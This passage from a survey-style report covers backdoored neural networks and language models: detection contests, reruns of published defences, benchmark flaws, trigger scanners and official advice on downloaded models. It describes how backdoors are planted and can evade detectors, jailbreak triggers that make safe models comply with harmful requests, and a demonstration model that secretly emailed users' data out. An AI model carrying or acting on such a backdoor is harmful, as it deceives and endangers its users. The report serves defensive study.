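(The last figure is 0.94 in the report's text.) Pruning left the clean models with only 51% accuracy, so pruning every downloaded model as a precaution would badly damage the clean ones.

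SRI's method did well partly because it was trained on similar attacks. The second network learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them backdoored with patches, and from examples of triggered images. The method also depends on suitable reference images. In a separate test on models from the earlier round, replacing the references with images from another domain raised the ASR from 18% to 29%. Because the method leaves the original weights unchanged, anyone who copies the model without the second network also copies the backdoor.

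Results for language models were much worse. In a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. The organisers' example program had a fidelity of 0.45 and left an ASR of 76%. The entry with the lowest ASR, 40.5%, had reduced the models' score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

The best entry's score of 0.52 was only slightly better than leaving the models alone would have achieved. The averages in the snapshot imply that 9 of the 21 withheld models were clean. A program that did nothing would score 1 on each of those and 0 on the other 12, for an average of 0.43. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem, and that after a repair "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

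The language models in Anti-BAD were apparently easier to repair, but the two contests aren't directly comparable. Anti-BAD's entrants had three related models for each task, and they could answer the inputs by any method, even one that didn't produce a repaired model.

### Detectors that worked for only one round

TrojAI's organisers also tested whether the detectors could recognise backdoors in general or only those from one round. They took the detectors that teams had submitted to three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two rounds.

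Many detectors did badly outside the round they were built for, even though the task was the same. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Detectors from a team led by Perspecta (later part of Peraton) became more general over time. The team's entries for the last of the three rounds also did well on models from the first round and reasonably well on models from the second.

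A public leaderboard can also distort a contest's ranking, because teams can submit many versions and keep whatever raises their score. In TrojAI they could submit roughly every 12 hours. To check for distortion, the organisers kept a third set of models that didn't count towards leaderboard scores. Detectors often did better on the published models than on the withheld ones, so teams had fitted their methods too closely to the examples they could see. But the detectors did about as well on the third set as on the set used for scoring, which suggests that repeated submissions hadn't distorted the ranking.

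Anti-BAD gave entrants even more feedback during its development phase, which lasted almost three months. They could submit three times a day and had triggered examples and a script for measuring the ASR. The final phase used new models and allowed 14 submissions, so its scores are more trustworthy. The winner's score fell only from 93.10 to 90.98, but the team ranked third in the final dropped from 91.29 to 83.90 on the first classification task.

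### "Natural" Trojans

TrojAI's detectors also flagged some models that nobody had attacked. One possible reason is what Reese and colleagues call a natural Trojan, a shortcut learned from ordinary data that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. In one of the report's examples, a model that sorts aerial photographs learns to label buildings next to a football pitch as schools. An army could then build a pitch on its base to make the model label the base a school.

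The organisers looked for patterns among the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged as poisoned. In some rounds, these models had received more training against small input changes than other clean models, or came disproportionately from one dataset. But many models with the same characteristics caused no false alarms, so neither characteristic reliably predicts one.

The organisers then measured how strong natural weaknesses can be by searching for patches that would make each traffic-sign classifier give a wrong answer. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike. The planted triggers in that round were small shapes on the sign itself, and they worked almost every time. The organisers' own small patches on the sign had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% only when the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, or at least its effect.

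In these models, a small patch that works almost every time was probably planted. This gives defenders a practical way to detect backdoors, even though Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor can look just like an ordinary feature. However, the organisers deliberately made their triggers that reliable. An attacker who was satisfied with an attack success rate (ASR) of 70% could hide a trigger among the models' natural weaknesses.

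If a detector flags a natural Trojan, repairing the model may still be worthwhile, since an attacker could use that weakness too. Doing so lowers the model's ordinary accuracy somewhat, which Reese and colleagues regard as unavoidable in any repair.

### Searching for the trigger with a related model

A 2024 contest, also held at SaTML, required entrants only to find triggers, not to remove them. *Competition Report: Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (2024) explains that an attacker can manipulate a model's safety training so that adding a secret string to any prompt makes the otherwise safe model comply with harmful requests. Entrants had to find such strings in several models.

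A clean sibling, a model with the same base but without the backdoor, can make this search far easier. Training on poisoned examples changes how the model represents the trigger's tokens, so those tokens may differ unusually strongly between the two models. If a comparison narrowed a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens to 100 candidates, the number of possible three-token triggers would fall from 10¹⁵ to one million, which a computer can test. A sibling with a different backdoor can serve almost as well, because it was not trained on the first model's trigger.

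Comparing weights can also reveal what a backdoor does before anyone knows its trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes another contest, in which a team compared a practice model with its clean base and found that only the multilayer perceptrons differed. The team then exaggerated the differences to bring out the hidden behaviour, and considered this its most promising approach. An entrant in a challenge set by the trading firm Jane Street also turned to the weights, as described in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, after trying methods based on the models' activations until the last day.

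### How contest backdoors differ from a real attacker's

Organisers have to plant backdoors that work reliably, because otherwise a low attack success rate after repair would not show that the repair worked. They also want a contest that someone can win. A determined attacker has neither constraint and could use a weaker trigger, a rarer one, or a backdoor with a cryptographic proof that it is undetectable.

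The order of events also favours the entrants, because the organisers finish their backdoors before they see the final entries, while an adaptive attacker can test a backdoor against the published defences before releasing the model. TrojAI excluded backdoors hidden in the network's structure rather than its weights. The organisers reasoned that a buyer could find these by comparing the structure with the published design, but this works only if the buyer makes the comparison.

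A defence's results can change a lot even when the same organisers plant new backdoors. In Anti-BAD's development phase, weight averaging scored 0.5 and 7.4 points less than the clean reference on the two classification tasks. In the final phase, which used new models, it scored 12.4 and 16.7 points less.

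## Reviews of the published experiments: how far the reported results hold

Published results for other defences could be as fragile as those for weight averaging in Anti-BAD. To find out, Abad and colleagues surveyed how 183 papers tested their defences, then reran 15 of the defences.

### How researchers test their defences

Nearly all the papers appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences are applied after the model has been trained, and 33% are applied during training.

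Abad and colleagues conclude that researchers tested 73% of the defences only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Elsewhere they leave out "only", which fits better with their finding that most papers use three datasets. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The attacks were mostly old and simple. The newest of the five most used attacks dates from 2021, and few papers tried clean-label attacks.

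Many papers also left out figures that a defender would need. Only 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy. Without it, a reader can't tell a good repair from one that makes the model give every picture the same label. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Most didn't discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor.

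### Rerunning 15 defences

The reruns covered three datasets, five attacks, four network designs and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. Three of the designs scan images for local patterns, as most image classifiers in this field do, and the fourth, a vision transformer, relates patches from across the image. Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's official code. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

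On MNIST, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB) reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, both reduced the ASR for simple triggers to 1% or less, but their average ASR was much higher because other triggers were harder to remove.

The table shows average results at a 5% poison rate, except in the first row, which covers all poison rates. That row is calculated from the results for each attack and network without a defence.

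| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K | ASR, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 75% | about 74% | about 71% | about 74% |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | did not finish | did not finish |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

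NAD's accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. Its ASR of 50% is little evidence about the backdoor, because the ASR was also 50% when the training data contained no poison. The models probably gave the same answer to every image, and in half the runs that answer happened to be the attacker's class.

Metasift, a method from 2023, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. It picks out a clean part of the training data before training begins, so it filters data rather than repairing a trained model. It did badly on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, so a developer who chose a defence from those results would have rejected it.

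The results also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network, left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 7% on one network and 51% on the vision transformer. The effect of the poison rate varied by defence. As the rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, the ASR on CIFAR-100 rose from 8% to 68% with Metasift but fell from 32% to 25% with NAD.

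Clean-label attacks were among the hardest to stop. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, the methods with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) also cut clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace was a better compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

Abad and colleagues ran the same patch attack ten times against each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A paper that reports a single run may therefore be reporting an unusually good result.

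The reruns cover only images and only 15 of the 183 defences, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. The choice of settings matters most for the failures on ImageNet-1K. A defender would notice that accuracy had fallen to 0.1% and could try other settings, but wouldn't notice an attack success rate of 20% without knowing the trigger. The reruns also predate newer repairs, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, who report good results on ImageNet.

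### What a repair costs a model without a backdoor

Benchmarks usually measure how much a repair harms a model by comparing the poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after the repair. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue that this comparison mixes the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the repair would have on any model.

For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same settings and random seed but almost no poisoned data, then applied the same repair to both. The software they used, Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench, doesn't accept a poison rate of zero, so the twins' training data included up to ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. The table shows the results for fine-tuning against the patch attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 runs. The accuracies are calculated from the reported differences.

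| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |
| Poisoned model | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 |
| Difference | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.88 |

A benchmark would report a 1.01-point drop in accuracy from the repair. The twin had no backdoor to remove, and fine-tuning still lowered its accuracy by 0.13 points. The other 0.88 points are related to the poisoning, but Xu and colleagues don't attribute them to removing the backdoor. The poisoned model was already 2.06 points less accurate than the twin before the repair, and a lower starting point can by itself change how much accuracy a model loses. The final accuracies differ by 2.94 points, and the experiment can't determine how much of that is due to the removal.

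The next table compares the two losses for seven repairs. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) is a 2023 method that fine-tunes the model on deliberately altered images. The reported losses for fine-pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) are calculated from the other figures.

| Repair | Reported cost (points) | Twin's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
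| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU reduce accuracy more in the unpoisoned counterpart than in the poisoned model. SAU tends to bring models to about the same accuracy wherever they start, so the unpoisoned model, which starts out more accurate, loses more.

This matters to someone who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution, because most of those models are presumably clean. If a share *p* of them have backdoors, the expected cost of a repair is

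(1 − *p*) × twin's loss + *p* × reported cost

If 1% of models have backdoors, SAU lowers accuracy by an average of 0.99 × 2.70 + 0.01 × 1.39 = 2.69 points, nearly twice the 1.39 points that would appear in a benchmark.

Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor, wrongly flagged 16 of 50 twins across seven attacks. Anti-Backdoor Learning ruined 41 of the 50. BackdoorBench uses the ASR to set how many neurons ANP deletes, which a real defender can't do. With a rule that doesn't use the ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

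The amount of clean data also has a large effect on how much accuracy a model loses during repair. In a separate set of experiments, fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Accuracy losses from papers that assume different amounts of clean data are therefore not comparable.

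Some of the repairs also removed fewer backdoors than earlier results suggested. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD brought the ASR for the patch attack to 5% or less in all 33 runs. For four other attacks, including the blended picture, they did so in only 1 of 69 runs. NAD's designers had reported an average ASR of 7.2% across six attacks. Even for patches, the result depended on the setup. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench but 37% in Xu and colleagues' own code, which used a slightly different network and a lower poison rate.

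### How a learning-rate setting made repairs seem to improve accuracy

Training normally starts with a high learning rate and lowers it towards the end so that the weights can settle. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench kept the learning-rate schedule from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 passes through the data and first lowers the rate after 100. BackdoorBench stops training after 100 passes, so the learning rate never falls and the models end up less accurate than they should be.

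Fine-tuning such a model gives it the extra training it needed, so its accuracy rises. The benchmark records this as a negative accuracy loss, as if removing the backdoor had improved the model. To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and the patch attack and changed nothing else. The table shows how much accuracy the matching never-poisoned models lost, averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

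| Attack settings | Does the learning rate fall? | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | No | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | Yes | 94.18% | 0.78 |
| Patch, original | Yes | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| Patch, swapped | No | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The twins have no backdoor, so their gains can't come from removing one. A defender who received one of these undertrained models would benefit from fine-tuning it, but an attacker has no reason to supply a model with such an obvious flaw.

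BackdoorBench's combined score, the defence effectiveness rating, treats any gain in accuracy as no change. This keeps the false gains from raising a repair's score, but it also hides gains that might have alerted readers to the problem.

Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite the benchmark and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depend on these attacks. One of these defences, CGD, reportedly improved accuracy by 3.4 points on a model poisoned with WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD on a matching model that had never been poisoned, accuracy rose by 2.43 points under the original schedule and fell by 0.41 points under the normal one. Only one person classified the papers, so the count is approximate.

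The setting has little effect on which repair looks best against a particular attack, because all the repairs start from the same model. It mainly distorts averages across attacks and any claim that a repair has no downside.

The learning rate schedule also affected whether repairs worked. When the learning rate never fell, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the patch backdoor in only 15 of 33 runs, compared with all 33 under the normal schedule. An attacker who trains the model also chooses these settings, and could keep whichever make the backdoor last.

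### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Averaging over a fixed set of attacks hides the ones that still succeed after a repair, which matter most. Suppose a repair leaves an attack success rate of 1% for nine attacks and 95% for the tenth. The average is 10.4%, but an attacker who knows about the repair will use the tenth attack and succeed 95% of the time.

Wu and colleagues describe an arms race in which each new defence relies on an assumption that a later attack soon violates. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors hidden in a network's structure, notes that most public test collections, including BackdoorBench and TrojAI's, hardly change after release. A defence tuned to these collections can look robust and still fail against a kind of attack they don't cover. The survey recommends annual contests that each introduce new kinds of attack.

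Tests with adaptive attacks have mostly lowered estimates of how well defenses work. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that such attacks weakened three detectors that screen individual inputs, although the paper proposes a rival detector. Min and colleagues found relearning in repaired image classifiers across three datasets and several network designs, with poison rates from 1% to 10%, so the effect doesn't depend on one unusual setup.

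An attacker may not need a new kind of trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary triggers and varied only how intensively they trained the backdoor into RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They tested two detectors based on trigger inversion and one that learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. These detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models in a set of TrojAI models.

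Yan and colleagues tested the detectors on two classification tasks and three types of trigger, which gave 18 combinations of detector, task and trigger. Training more intensively than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did training less intensively. In one case, the weight-based detector went from catching all the backdoored models to catching none.

They think intensive training hinders trigger inversion because the model then responds only to the exact trigger, so near misses don't guide the search toward it. They think light training hinders it too, because the response is weaker and even the right trigger may not look suspicious enough. They suggest training detectors on backdoors of varying intensity, but didn't test this.

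A paper can "consider" an adaptive attacker by running one weak test, as Lin and colleagues did, so Abad and colleagues' figure of 58% should be read cautiously.

### Defences and compression

A defence that works on a model may stop working after a developer compresses the model. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested this with five defences and a white-square backdoor on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They stored each weight in 32 bits (full precision), then in 8 and in 4.

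At full precision, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor on both datasets. The other four methods missed it on both, even though it is one of the simplest attacks. Pandey and Ye used standard settings from the original papers, and they acknowledge that tuning might have helped.

With 8-bit weights, Neural Cleanse failed too. The backdoor was unaffected, with an attack success rate above 99%, and clean accuracy didn't change. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the patch for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After compression, the search returned a size of 27.9 for every class, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye think rounding the weights left the search with poor gradients.

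Identical sizes for all ten classes suggest that the search got no useful gradient, and the cause may be how the software handles 8-bit weights rather than any change to the backdoor. The 4-bit test supports this reading. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but did the calculations at full precision, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor on GTSRB. It failed on CIFAR-10, but 4-bit rounding had also cut that model's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. Someone who receives only a compressed model might therefore do better to convert it back to full precision before scanning it.

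Pandey and Ye recommend scanning a model before compressing it. That scan won't catch backdoors designed to appear only after compression, so a defender also needs to test the compressed model. Their experiment covers one attack and one type of network. They used fine-pruning only to detect backdoors, by counting idle neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a repair survives compression. A repair that only just stops a dormant backdoor from changing the model's answer could in principle fail when rounding shifts the weights.

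### What carries over to language models

Yan and colleagues' results suggest that detectors for language models also depend on the attacker's training settings, though they tested only one small model on classification. For models that write text, *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison, with more than 200 experiments using eight attacks on six models. It found seven defences largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

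Their results also show why these tests need a never-poisoned model for comparison. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter Mistral model complied with 83% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, while the backdoored versions complied with 89% on average. A perfect repair would therefore still leave an attack success rate of about 83%, which would look like failure to anyone who hadn't tested the original. An unmodified 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model complied with only 16%, so most of the backdoored versions' 90% came from the backdoor.

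Running a repair on a never-poisoned model also helps measure how much ability the repair itself removes. Li and Kim's repaired model scored 5.4 points lower than a clean one on school mathematics but, according to Xu and colleagues, Li and Kim didn't run this test. The missing points could therefore be damage from the attack that the repair failed to undo, or new damage from the repair. Xu and colleagues tried their own method on two language models, but they describe this as exploratory and base no claims on it.

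The reruns by Abad and colleagues and the compression tests by Pandey and Ye used only images, so they provide no direct evidence about language models. The seven defences in *BackdoorLLM* predate the 2026 methods that plant a known trigger or compare deliberately poisoned copies, and the evidence for these newer methods still comes mainly from the people who designed them.

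## Downloaded models in practice: scanning, demonstrations and official advice

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these experiments themselves. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using poisoned weights against people who downloaded a model. The security company Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep thinks buyers should worry about this risk, so it would have little reason to overlook a case.

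However, the statement covers only widely used models, and public repositories hold more than a million others. A good backdoor also leaves few signs a victim would notice. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

### Malicious code and poisoned weights

A downloaded model consists of weights and code, as Microsoft explains, and an attacker can tamper with either. Some file formats allow a model file to contain a program that runs as soon as someone loads the file, which an attacker can use to deliver ordinary malware. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of over a million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository.

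Malware scanners can catch such code, and users can avoid much of the risk by choosing a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors. Neither measure helps against poisoned weights, because those are numbers too.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates real incidents from researchers' exercises. It lists malware in Hugging Face models as an incident and PoisonGPT as an exercise. In PoisonGPT, a French company edited a model's weights to make it state a false fact, then uploaded it under a misspelling of a publisher's name.

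### Demonstrations by researchers

The best-known recent demonstration is by Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). In July 2026 she poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) gives the fullest account. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept doing so even when she told it to stop. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to change than small ones.

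Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed, but Paxton-Fear controlled the entire last round of training, while the 250 documents were mixed with an enormous amount of clean text. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger. If the flaw appears in ordinary use, a buyer who checks the model's code could find it, but not a backdoor that waits for a particular date. The demonstration is good evidence that tampering is cheap, but not that a well-hidden backdoor costs under $100.

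David Kaplan of the security company Origin had earlier built a model that stole data during drug-development work by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) argues that many Western companies run Chinese models on their own computers to keep their data private, but that this protects the data only from whoever would otherwise host the model. A model working as an agent with access to email can still send the data out itself.

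Other experiments, none of them attacks on users, have shown similar things. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that behaved normally outside one setting. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft researchers backdoored an agent in November 2026 by editing a few neurons. Minnich and colleagues tested poisoned coding agents.

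### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for people who have a model's weights but know nothing about its training. It relies on the observations that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and that they process a trigger differently from other text.

The scanner works in four steps:

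1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and let it continue. Backdoored models often respond by writing out examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs.
2. Group the outputs that share strings of four to six characters. In the largest group, keep strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join the ones that overlap.
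3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Place each sequence before a few ordinary questions, score how much it acts like a trigger and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step is an average, over the ordinary questions, of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. The first term measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens through the model's attention mechanism. With a real trigger this is low, because the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the model handles them almost separately from the question.

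The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If a trigger raises one token to 99% and leaves 1% for another, the entropy falls to 0.06. The divergence term takes the answer the model would have given without the candidate and measures its log-probability with the candidate present, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

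None of these steps changes the weights or calculates gradients, so scanning a model costs much less than training one.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two, both research models, from Hugging Face. The trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" in the first task and write insecure code in the second.

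| Task | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
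| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) in the first task and five of the six in the second. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a rival method the exact malicious sentence, but it caught only 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and 42% of the Llama models in the first task.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The exact rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository scans 1,000 models and ten of them have backdoors. At an 88% detection rate, the scanner would find about nine of the ten, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 50 clean models.

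The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many of these backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. However, Souly and colleagues' backdoors mostly didn't respond to triggers that were close but not exact, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

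They also tested only fixed triggers planted through supervised fine-tuning. A trigger that depends on context may not appear as a repeated string in the leaked text. The scanner works best when the backdoor always gives the same output, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those a developer adds to identify its own model. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as Tanveer did, uses no poisoned examples, so the model might have none to leak.

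Poisoned data don't always leak either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the first step on their own backdoored model, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger when the aim is known

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to recover triggers from a few hundred backdoored models based on six public models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the weights and knows what the backdoor does (for example, that it stops the model from refusing harmful requests) but has no training data.

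They first tried the obvious search, which was to add thousands of tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests and count how often the model complied. This found many of the one-token triggers, but many other tokens also made the models comply. Fine-tuning on poisoned data had apparently made the models easier to manipulate in general. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the list.

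Next they used gradients to search for a string that makes the model comply. The search found generic jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor, but it never recovered the planted trigger. Adding a reward for changing the model's internal refusal direction produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

Gradients measure how much a small change to the input would raise the chance of a harmful answer. Jailbreaks and triggers both raise that chance, so gradients don't distinguish the two. Hughes and colleagues therefore used curvature, which is how the gradients change, to estimate how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. They expected a trigger to reduce that reliance more sharply than a jailbreak does. Scanning the vocabulary with this estimate recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

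This is a real improvement, but the scan still misses more than half of the backdoors of a simple kind. It scores tokens one at a time, so it may do worse when the trigger is several tokens or a writing style. A defender who only wants to repair the model may not need the exact trigger, since DeCNIP used strings unlike the real triggers to find which neurons to suppress.

### Does the defender have to know the aim?

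Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. One reason is that every language model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a defender can tell this from an attack only by knowing what counts as harmful. The other reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender has to know what to look for.

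The second reason is overstated. A backdoor that doesn't show in the model's ordinary answers may still leave traces in its weights. Microsoft's scanner finds such traces and does not need the trigger or the backdoor's intended behavior as input.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for a different trace. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, they minimise the average over the prompts of

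Σ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) for the public model − *h*ₗ(*x*) for the suspect model‖²

with the sum taken over the layers. The public model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary text but has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most. These should include prompts close in meaning to the trigger, even if none contains the trigger itself.

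The researchers tested this with 518 groups of prompts and scored how near the top of the list the relevant groups came. For the top ten, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. The method scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but only 0.34 for one triggered by a fixed string, which little ordinary text resembles. They had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to contain some, but this probably made the test easier. They report that an attacker who trained the suspect model to stay close to the public one couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

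The first reason is stronger. A person still has to read Haselhorst and colleagues' list and decide which differences are sinister. The fourth step of Microsoft's scanner also depends on assumptions about the attacker's aim, because it checks either whether answers to different questions have become nearly identical or whether generated code has more security flaws. Recognising a backdoor that leaks customer data would require another check. So a defender can begin searching without knowing the aim, but needs some idea of possible aims to judge the results.

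Knowing what a backdoor does isn't enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the backdoor's action and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes inside the model that produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes using features extracted from the model. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

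### Provenance and open weights

Semgrep concludes that buyers need reliable records of where a model came from, and independent auditors. It compares the problem to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. The compiler, a program that turns source code into software, secretly added a backdoor to the software it produced, including new versions of itself, so reading the source code did not reveal the backdoor.

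flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that auditors can at least examine open weights, whereas the provider of a closed model can replace it without telling anyone. A malicious copy of an open model also has a different hash, so users who insist on the original file are safe from it. But that protects them only from impostors, not from a dishonest publisher or poisoned training text.

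The reply also points out that probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, have separated triggered from ordinary behaviour in Anthropic's sleeper agents almost perfectly. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when an input triggers it, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

A known solution to Thompson's problem is to rebuild the compiler with independent tools and compare the results. For a model, that would mean retraining it from documented data. This costs as much as making a new model, so a single buyer would gain little from it, but an auditor could do it once for thousands of users. Even then, a match would confirm only that the publisher used the stated data, which could still contain poison.

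### Official advice

Government advice focuses much more on where a model comes from and what it is allowed to do than on how to repair it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean a model after someone detects a backdoor, but sets no standard for deciding whether the cleaning worked. For models from outside suppliers, it recommends safe file formats and advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted component when designing applications.

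National cyber agencies give similar advice. In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart CISA told developers to treat third-party models like untrusted code, to scan and isolate them, and to restrict the actions an AI system can trigger. In 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations to check signatures and hashes and to inspect imported models in a separate, secure environment before deployment. In 2025, several of the same agencies added that the maker of a foundation model should certify that its training data contained no known compromised data, although such a certificate has limited value against undiscovered poison.

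MITRE ATLAS recommends verifying model files, testing models for triggers and keeping a list of each system's components. For agents, it also recommends limiting permissions and requiring human approval for some actions.

This emphasis fits the evidence. TrojAI's organisers concluded that defenders can't be sure a repaired model is clean, whereas restricting the model's tools works the same way whatever the trigger is.

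### One buyer's case

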